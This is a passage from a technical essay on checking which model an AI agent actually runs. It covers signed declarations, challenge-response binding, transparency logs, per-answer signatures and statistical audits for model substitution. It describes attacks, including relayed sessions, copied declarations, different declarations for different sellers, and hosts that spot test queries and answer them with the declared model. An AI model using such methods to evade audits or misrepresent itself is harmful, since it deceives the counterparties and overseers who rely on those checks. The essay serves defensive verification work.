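Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that the receiver of an agent's request compare what the agent should be running with what it is running. The agent's own organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a digest of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of the current model, tools and prompt, and the receiver refuses the request if the report does not match the token.

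The researchers tested the comparison in a simulation, with 75 trials for most attacks. When they silently replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the attack was never stopped without the check, because the replacement did the agent's work. With the check, it was stopped in every trial. When they altered the system prompt, the check raised the share of attacks stopped from 27 to 100 percent.

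These figures show that the comparison works when the report is accurate. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agent and nobody tried to fake a report. The results don't come from the separate software release that compares reports between organisations. Nguyen and Husain say their design can't detect false reports from a compromised host. In the laptop deal the host is Northgate, so the seller would still have to trust Northgate for premise 4.

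The design is more useful against honest mistakes. Suppose Northgate moved to a newer model in August but its BOM still lists M. An automatic report would name the newer model, and the seller's software would detect the mismatch. A fresh challenge would probably miss it, because Northgate's software would sign the random number along with the digest of the old BOM. An expiry date helps if it makes an employee reread the BOM before re-signing it, but not if a program renews the signature every week. The log helps if Northgate has registered a newer declaration for another customer, since the seller can then ask why it received the old one.

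### Copied declarations and forwarded sessions

Suppose Calder, the rival operator, gets hold of Northgate's signed declaration and sends it to the seller while posing as Northgate. The signature is valid, the key is Northgate's, and Northgate runs M. Only premise 5 is false, because the seller is talking to Calder's agent.

A fresh challenge stops this simple version. Northgate's BOM would have to list a public key for the agent, since a keyless signing key is gone after a few minutes. The seller sends a random number n, and the agent answers with

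s = Sign(n ‖ d)

where d is the digest of the declaration. Calder doesn't have the agent's private key, so it can't compute s. It also can't reuse an old answer, because n is new each time. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for mutual checks between agents, uses random numbers in this way, each valid once and for a limited time.

Calder can get around the challenge by passing it on. It poses as a seller to Northgate's agent, sends n as its own challenge, and returns Northgate's signature to the real seller. It can then pass messages in both directions and change details such as the delivery address. The seller ships forty laptops to Calder and invoices the manufacturer.

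To prevent this, the signature has to cover the connection too. The software at both ends of an encrypted connection can compute a value t from that connection's secret keys, and another connection gives a different value. The agent now signs

s = Sign(n ‖ d ‖ t)

Suppose t is 51 on the connection between the seller and Calder, and 88 on the one between Calder and Northgate. Northgate's agent signs 88, but the seller's software checks the signature against 51, so the check fails. Calder can't make the two values equal, because each connection's keys depend on fresh random numbers from both ends.

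The same problem arises even for servers with hardware attestation. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who reads a client's requests and relays them to the genuine service, so the replies look right. The client sees a valid identity and a valid hardware report, but they don't belong to the endpoint that receives its data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise calls schemes weak if they tie the hardware report only to a random number and not to something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate.

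How long a key lasts also matters. Gu and colleagues show that if one reusable key both identifies the service and carries the hardware's endorsement, a thief who copies that key can carry out the attack using ordinary equipment. If the seller's BOM lists such a key for six months, the thief could answer challenges for up to six months. Northgate can limit the damage by having the agent make a new key for each session and signing that key with a better-protected one.

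A session-bound key doesn't stop Northgate from accepting the seller's connection, signing everything correctly and handing the messages to Calder's agent, or to an employee who types the replies. The seller has proof that it is connected to Northgate, but not of which process writes the answers. Calder could also copy the text of the declaration and sign it under its own name. That would be an ordinary false declaration rather than forwarding, like Northgate's claim to run M when it runs C.

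### Different declarations for different sellers

Suppose Northgate tells this seller that its agent can spend at most 50,000 euros an order, and tells a second seller, who is offering a larger deal, that the limit is 500,000. Each seller has a declaration with a valid signature and no reason to doubt it.

If the two sellers compare files, they can prove that Northgate contradicted itself, just as two signed lists of training data could expose Fennel. *VCT* (2026), a system for keeping verifiable records of conversations with language models, uses the same kind of evidence against a server that shows different histories to different devices. But the declarations have to name the same agent and period, or Northgate can claim that they describe two agents.

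Sellers who don't know each other need a log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standards document published in March 2026, defines one for signed statements of any kind. In an earlier draft, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), whoever registers a statement gets a receipt, a proof of inclusion like the one Rekor supplies. If sellers refused declarations without a receipt, Northgate would have to register both versions, and a search for the agent's name would find them.

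The draft defines a good log as one that can't show different versions of itself to different people. *Fortress* (2026) explains that existing transparency systems guarantee only that honest users will eventually detect such a split view, and that users need a shared bulletin board or some way to compare what they have seen. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) models the second method and finds that a monitor can detect a dishonest log if users pass on the signed snapshots they have received. Somebody therefore has to watch the log's operator as well as Northgate, but one log can serve thousands of sellers, so the added work per seller is small.

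The log is also slow, since the second seller's declaration may appear a week after the first seller has shipped. If Northgate registers only salted digests to protect its business, the seller can see that two declarations exist but not how they differ.

| What happens | Fresh challenge | Session-bound key | Public log of declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate declares M and runs C | No effect | No effect | Keeps the false claim on record |
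| Northgate forgets to update its BOM | Helps only if somebody rereads the BOM before signing | Adds nothing to the challenge | Shows a newer declaration, if Northgate registered one |
| Calder presents Northgate's declaration | Stops it, unless Calder passes the challenge on | Stops it | No effect |
| Calder relays the session to Northgate | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Northgate hands the session to Calder | No effect | No effect | No effect |
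| Northgate gives two sellers different declarations | No effect | No effect | Exposes it once somebody compares the entries |

### Who runs the agent

So far Northgate has run M on its own machines. Other arrangements change whom the seller has to trust for each premise.

| Who runs what | Premise 3: the digests match | Premise 4: those files are loaded | Premise 5: that process answers | Premise 6: nothing undeclared |
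|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller runs the whole agent | The seller checks | The seller checks | The seller checks | The seller checks, except for outside services |
| Northgate hosts M | The seller checks | Northgate's word | Northgate's word | Northgate's word |
| Halden hosts its closed model Q, and Northgate runs the rest | Nothing to compare | Halden's word | Northgate's word that it uses Q | The word of both |
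| A neutral firm hosts the agent with M | The seller checks | The host's word | The host's word | The host's word, except for outside services |

If Northgate sends the seller its scaffold, prompt and tools, the seller can hash the files and run the agent itself. The seller would then know almost everything it wanted to know, but it could also read or delete Northgate's secret limit of 1,150 euros a laptop. Northgate would now have to trust the seller, which is no improvement for an agent that bargains. The arrangement suits tasks in which both sides want the same thing, such as checking that an order form is complete.

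Halden's model is closed, so the seller has no digests to compare. Even with the provider's certificate that Chu proposes, the seller must trust Halden for premise 4. Halden has no stake in the laptop deal and no reason to deceive this particular seller, but it might serve everyone a cheaper version of Q to save money.

Northgate may also reach Halden through a router, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) argues that if a router's code reshapes what passes through it, a signature on the response proves only that the router's code ran, not that the provider received the exact request or that its exact answer came back. The paper's own router therefore forwards everything unchanged.

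A neutral host could help the seller more. Suppose a hosting firm called Merrow loads M, runs the agent, holds its key and signs the declaration, so Northgate can no longer swap the model by itself. Merrow also has to control updates, because if Northgate can log in and change the prompt, Merrow's signature gives the seller little more assurance than Northgate's. Merrow has to hold the connection to the seller too, or Northgate could rewrite messages on the way.

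Northgate would presumably pay Merrow, which gives some reason for doubt. But Merrow would lose all its customers' trust if it lied for one of them, and the seller would have to investigate only one host instead of every operator that wants credit. Without special hardware, this seems the best way to keep the price limit from the seller.

### Checking the signature as the model loads

Software that runs models can verify the producer's signature automatically. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that does this in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers across many machines. The administrator marks a program as needing a verified model, and the tool checks M against Fennel's signature before letting the program start. If the check fails, the program doesn't start. Sigstore called the tool alpha software and an early proof of concept.

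*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes adding a signature check to KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes. KServe's developers had not yet accepted the proposal. The check would run in the component that downloads the model, because every byte passes through it. It would block the program if the signature is missing, not only if it is wrong, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature.

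Speed is not a good reason to skip the digest check, because software can hash the files as they download. On one test machine, downloading 140 GB took about 37 minutes. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1 percent to that time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to almost 57 minutes.

Kliukovkin's design has two gaps that matter even to an honest operator. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files after the check but before the program that runs the model reads them. As in the seller's own check, last year's release would also pass unless the rule names the model and version too. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) closes the first gap by verifying the files in memory and passing those same bytes to the program that runs the model, without opening the files again.

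Both Kubernetes designs assume that the people who run the machines are honest. Kliukovkin states this assumption and trusts the cluster's settings, control software and machines. If an administrator leaves off the mark, Sigstore's tool checks nothing. Northgate can learn from these tools that nobody tampered with M on the way to its servers. If it tells the seller that the check passed, the seller has only Northgate's word for it. A passed check makes an accidental mismatch less likely, so Northgate's statement supports premise 4 a little if the seller already believes that Northgate is honest.

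### Outside auditors

An auditor could visit Northgate, hash the files that the agent has loaded, read the prompt and sign a statement about both. The seller would then rely on the auditor for premises 4 and 6, but only for the day of the visit.

Suppose Northgate runs C on a tenth of all days, and the auditor comes unannounced on 12 random days a year. The chance that none of the visits falls on a day when Northgate runs C is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. The auditor would need 29 visits to bring it below 5 percent. Announced visits are much less effective, since Northgate can load M the evening before.

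Northgate might also use C only with small sellers it doesn't expect to complain. The auditor would then have to pick sessions at random as well as days, and see which process handled each one. That requires the auditor's own software on Northgate's machines, so it might be simpler to pay Merrow to host the agent.

A declaration could record how closely somebody examined each part. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* gives every skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested, or formally proven to stay within its stated powers. The software that loads a skill rejects any manifest that claims a higher level than its signer may grant. In the original scheme the operator sets the level, so the seller could adopt the same rule and accept "tested" only from auditors it has chosen.

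### Signing every answer

A declaration covers the agent in general. The provider of a closed model could instead sign each answer the model gives. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes this in the Internet-Draft that also covers signatures on quantised weights. It links a series of signed records, each with the digest of the one before: the training data, the weights, any quantised copy and the deployment. The deployment record ties a public key to the digest of the weights on the server. For each answer, the server signs a short message with

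- the digest of the answer
- the model's name, version and weights digest
- the time, a number that it uses only once, and a sequence number
- optionally, the digest of the prompt.

The client fetches Halden's public key from a fixed address on Halden's website and verifies the signature. It also checks that the time is recent, within 300 seconds by default, and that it hasn't seen the number before.

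Northgate is Halden's client, but it could forward the signature with every message to the seller. A valid signature would be better evidence than the BOM because Halden would be vouching for this particular text.

Northgate could still get around it by letting C write a message, then sending Q the instruction "Repeat this text exactly". Halden would truthfully sign the result. Sharif recognises that anyone with access to the model can obtain signed answers to inputs of their choice, and suggests limiting the number of requests and including the digest of the prompt. A limit wouldn't stop Northgate, which needs only a handful of messages per deal. The digest would expose the trick only if the seller could see the prompt, which contains the secret price limit. The signature also fails if Northgate's scaffold changes even a comma of Q's output, so the seller would need the raw output.

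The draft doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest provider either. It lists the silent switch to a cheaper model among the threats it addresses, but Halden could make that switch and keep signing the old digest, because Halden publishes the keys and states the digest itself. The deployment record has a place for a hardware report, which could settle whether Halden had switched models, but none of the nine steps for verifying the whole chain includes checking that report.

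Two details of the draft would cause trouble in practice. The signed message includes the model's version and the deployment's identifier, but the web headers that carry the signature omit both, so the client has to find them elsewhere before it can verify the signature. The draft also recommends that a provider remove an old key from its website 30 days after replacing it. If Halden replaced its key on the day of the deal, the old key would disappear just as the manufacturer's payment fell due, so the seller should save a copy. The draft has expired, but it is still a useful sketch of how a provider could vouch for individual answers.

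### What hardware attestation would add

Hardware attestation would support premise 4, premise 5 and part of premise 6. If the chip's report includes a measurement of M's files as the machine loads them, the seller can compare it with the digests that Fennel signed. If the report also covers the seller's random number and a key unique to this connection, it shows that the measured machine is at the other end. Gu and colleagues build this kind of link into their system. For premise 6, the report can cover the scaffold, the prompt and any adapter if somebody has set up the machine to measure them. It cannot cover a tool on another firm's server or a web page that the agent reads during the deal. Sokolov tried the basic protocol on a software imitation of a security chip. The checking program accepted a good report, flagged one with a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old report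 and a forged record attached to a genuine report. This shows that the steps work together, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack, and the model measurement was a stand-in rather than the digest of an actual model. With real hardware, the seller would still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever compares the measurements, but it would no longer have to trust Northgate about which model is running.

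## Testing a declaration from outside

Even without hardware attestation, the seller can send the agent messages and compare its replies with M's. Northgate's manifest identifies M's exact files, so the seller can download them and run M on its own machine. Researchers developed tests of this kind for customers who rent a model by name and can't see what the host runs.

### What audits in 2026 found

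Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, audited 96 endpoints, each of them one host's offer of one model, on the router OpenRouter. They covered 13 open models. Parikh asked every endpoint 96 questions such as "Name a smell", four times each, and compared the one-word answers with those of 94 known models. At 92 endpoints, the answers were closest to those of the claimed model. The other four were:

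| Claimed model | Closest match | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | The host ran another company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The host ran the right model with its reasoning step turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved: a newer release under the old name, or text added before each question |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, and Grok 4.5 in later runs | Unresolved |

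The evidence is strongest for Maverick. Hosts bill by the token, a fragment of text, and different models split the same text differently. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages, the same as hosts of Gemma 4, while other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. Two of its three answers also identified the model as Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. By October 20, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

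Parikh also ran a stricter test, comparing each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, and 22 differed. These included the four in the table, but the other 18 still answered most like their declared model. Reasoning settings explain some of these differences. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before nearly every answer and three never did.

Unofficial resellers did much worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 but didn't say where they got them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identification test, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official ones. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

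Some of the eleven failures may be test errors, however. Two pointed to a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, a substitution that a provider trying to save money would have little reason to make. When Zhang and colleagues ran the identification test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of those serving the advertised model and missed 5 percent of the substitutes.

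Passing the test didn't guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed as the right model, yet they answered about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that all six third-party routes to a model differed from the official service, but it used only 12 fixed prompts and does not show why they differed. The failure rates in these audits depend heavily on whom the auditors tested and what they counted as a failure, so the seller can't use any of them to estimate how likely Northgate is to swap its model.

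### Comparing answers with M's own

Many later audits use or adapt a test from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It compares two sets of answers to see whether the same model could have written both. To test a hosted copy of M, the seller would:

1. Download M, check it against Fennel's manifest and run it with the declared settings.
2. Choose 25 prompts and collect about ten answers to each from its own M and ten from the host. Gao and colleagues asked for continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, up to 50 tokens long.
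3. Count, for any two answers to the same prompt, the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.

With w₁ for the average count between two of M's answers, w₂ for the average between two of the host's, and b for the average between one of M's and one of the host's, the distance is

D = w₁ + w₂ − 2b

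If the host runs M, D should be close to zero. Suppose each side answers one prompt twice, and treat each word as a token. M writes "the firm pays late" and "the firm pays early". The host writes "the buyer pays late" and "the buyer pays early". M's two answers agree in three positions, and so do the host's. The four pairs that mix the two sides agree in 3, 2, 2 and 3 positions, so b is 2.5 and

D = 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1

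To find out whether a distance of 1 is large, the seller shuffles the four answers into two groups of two. The three possible splits give distances of 1, 1 and −2. Two of the three are at least as large as the real distance, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 250 answers on each side, the seller can reshuffle a thousand times and report a mismatch if, say, fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one.

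In simulations with 250 answers a side, Gao and colleagues detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 percent. They detected all swaps between different models, except within the Llama family, where the rate fell to about three quarters.

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They could not say what caused most of the differences. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says no provider saw the results before publication.

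Some hosts also report the probability the model gave each token it wrote. The seller can run M on the same text and compare the probabilities. If the seller's copy gives the token "thirty" a probability of 0.62 and the host reports 0.61, rounding could explain the gap, but a report of 0.30 suggests a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this the strongest software method, since the probabilities are very sensitive to the weights. But a host can stop reporting them, and Northgate's agent sends the seller only finished messages.

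### How many probes a test needs

Suppose Northgate runs its cheaper model, C, and each answer from C has a 5 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that n probes all fail to detect C is 0.95ⁿ, so the seller needs 59 probes to detect it with 95 percent probability. If Northgate sends only a tenth of its traffic to C, each probe has a 0.5 percent chance of detecting it, and the seller needs 598 probes.

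This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The probes are independent of one another.
- Northgate chooses at random which messages go to C, without looking at their content.
- The seller recognises a revealing answer when it sees one.
- M never gives such an answer itself, so there are no false alarms.

The assumption about false alarms matters most. If M also gave a "revealing" answer 1 percent of the time, an honest Northgate would have a 45 percent chance of giving at least one over 59 probes and being accused. The seller therefore has to count revealing answers instead of making an accusation after the first. If it sent 181 probes and raised an alarm only at five or more revealing answers, it would still catch C 95 percent of the time and would accuse an honest operator less than 4 percent of the time.

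If only a tenth of the traffic went to C, the seller would have to distinguish a rate of 1.4 percent from one of 1 percent. That takes about 8,000 probes to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent, compared with about 600 when individual probes produce no false alarms.

Better probes greatly reduce these numbers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a request for a random sequence could separate the claimed model from others almost perfectly with a single query, while a request for one coin flip never could. Auditors can measure how informative a question is by trying it on known models before the real test.

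In experiments with real models, detection depended heavily on the substitute. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, mixed answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed one. In nine of their 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, 200 requests were enough to detect a 10 percent substitution at least 99 percent of the time. These answers were up to 400 tokens long, and a longer answer provides more evidence of a different model. But when the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform, the test missed it at least 93 percent of the time, even when it wrote 100 of 400 long answers. With 400 long answers, the test caught the same release from another provider practically every time.

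### Differences that aren't substitution

An honest host's answers rarely match the seller's exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with every model set to pick its most probable token each time. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the copies. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware, the software and how many customers' requests a server handles together. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer.

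The usual reply is to compare the host with a range of honest setups. Gao and colleagues reported a mismatch only if an endpoint differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision. Mei and colleagues went further and ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations, with different settings for randomness, precision and repeated words. For each answer, they computed

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

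A token is surprising if the claimed model gave it a low probability, and the expected surprise is the average for that model's own answers. Mei and colleagues then adjusted the assumed randomness so that the z scores centered on zero. This removes differences that affect every answer alike, as a host's choice of settings usually does. If a substitute model handles a few requests, a few answers will still have very high scores. The team counted the scores above 3 and reported a mismatch only if there were more than the honest configurations would normally produce.

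On 26 endpoints classified as honest, this raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. The classification relied on hosts' own documentation and a short test, so some of the 26 may not have been honest.

A host's system prompt is harder to allow for. One endpoint that openly adds its own prompt failed between 79 and 99 percent of their audits. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left the weights of five models unchanged and gave each model three different system prompts, one of them only a single space. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a substitution in 10 of the 15 cases. Hidden prompts seem to be common, since 44 percent of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints that Wang and colleagues scanned didn't follow the model's official conversation template, and some had added instructions.

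Their solution is to look at which tool the model chooses instead of what it writes. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names. Models have stable preferences that a system prompt seldom changes. In the same 15 cases, this test raised one false alarm. It also told the two models apart in all 630 pairings of different models, using 1,000 queries per model.

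Northgate could use this test on a company that hosts M for it. The seller can't use it on Northgate, because it has no way to give the purchasing agent new tools. One-word questions are easier to slip into a conversation. Suppose M answered "petrichor" in six of eight earlier trials of "Name a smell", C never did, and the known models gave 19 different answers between them. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count so that no answer has a probability of zero, and M's estimated probability is then

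(6 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.61

C answers "petrichor" with probability 0.01 and M with probability 0.61, so a single "petrichor" favors M by 61 to 1. A short system prompt lowered the method's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points when Parikh asked few questions. With 31 questions asked four times each, the method still picked the right model out of 94 more than 90 percent of the time.

Those prompts were only one sentence long. Northgate's prompt tells the agent to buy laptops, and its scaffold may block or rewrite anything else. The seller could ask for direct access to M, but Northgate could then run M for the test and C for the negotiation.

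An auditor who had seen the secret prompt could run their own copy of the agent, using M, scaffold 2.4 and that prompt. They could then put it and the deployed agent through the same practice negotiation and compare the messages. This would be a better test because it would cover the whole setup, including any undeclared adapter. None of the audits described here tried it on a full agent, and the agent's memory and the websites it reads would also cause differences in the messages.

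### When the operator recognises the test

A dishonest host can send questions that look like tests to the declared model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues warn that this defeats any test built on well-known questions. The usual defence is to use questions the host hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 scenarios, and it passed on those but failed on 12 new ones. The team recommends keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. Parikh suggests the same for one-word questions but hasn't tested it. Mei and colleagues draw their prompts partly from ordinary conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests.

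Keeping the test questions private doesn't help when a host randomly sends some requests to a different model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 20 percent of answers came from a quantised copy. Wang and colleagues' test accepted a host that claimed to serve GPT-5.4 but sent 60 percent of requests to GPT-5.4 mini. Wang and colleagues argue that a dishonest host has to serve the real model so often to pass that substitution brings limited benefit. But saving money on more than half its traffic might still be worthwhile for the host.

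Northgate knows who is asking, so it can use the even easier method of running M for every conversation with this seller until the credit comes through, however secret the questions are. To get around this, the seller needs other people to ask the questions. For example, a trade association could test Northgate's agent during ordinary quotes from several of its members and share the results.

### Closed models

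If Northgate's agent uses Halden's closed model Q, the seller has no weights to run, but it can buy access to Q from Halden and use that as the reference. Zhang and colleagues used the official services as references in this way. Wang and colleagues found that nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter all matched the same models bought from OpenAI.

This tests whether Northgate uses what Halden sells under the name Q. It can't show whether Halden has replaced Q for all its customers with something cheaper, because both sets of answers would change. The seller could compare saved answers from July with answers from October, as Gao and colleagues also suggest. A difference would show that something had changed, but an honest change of software could also cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires a trusted reference.

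### Why the seller wants both

The manifest lets the seller check Fennel's files, but the seller has only Northgate's word that the agent runs them. A test gives the seller independent evidence of what the agent runs. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Northgate runs C, and the test catches C 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags an honest operator 5 percent of the time. If Northgate passes, the chance that it runs C falls to about 0.3 percent. If it fails, the chance rises to only 50 percent, because honest operators are so much more common that false alarms are as likely as real detections. The seller should therefore repeat a failed test and ask for an explanation before refusing credit. A pass is much weaker evidence if Northgate could have recognised the test.

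The tester learns from the declaration what to compare the answers with. When an open model's developer doesn't host it, *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of model hosts, uses the best available third-party endpoint as its reference and marks the result as less reliable. A seller with Fennel's signed digests can check that it has the right files and run them itself as the reference.

A good declaration can also prevent false accusations. If the Kimi K2.5 host had declared that it turned reasoning off, Parikh could have tested the host against the same setting. Northgate should declare the precision, randomness settings and reasoning mode as well as the digests.

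Finally, if the test fails, the seller can hold Northgate to its signed declaration. The host of the Maverick endpoint responded to Parikh's finding by saying that it served the official release. If it had signed that statement and included the files' digests, its customers could have used it in a claim for a refund.
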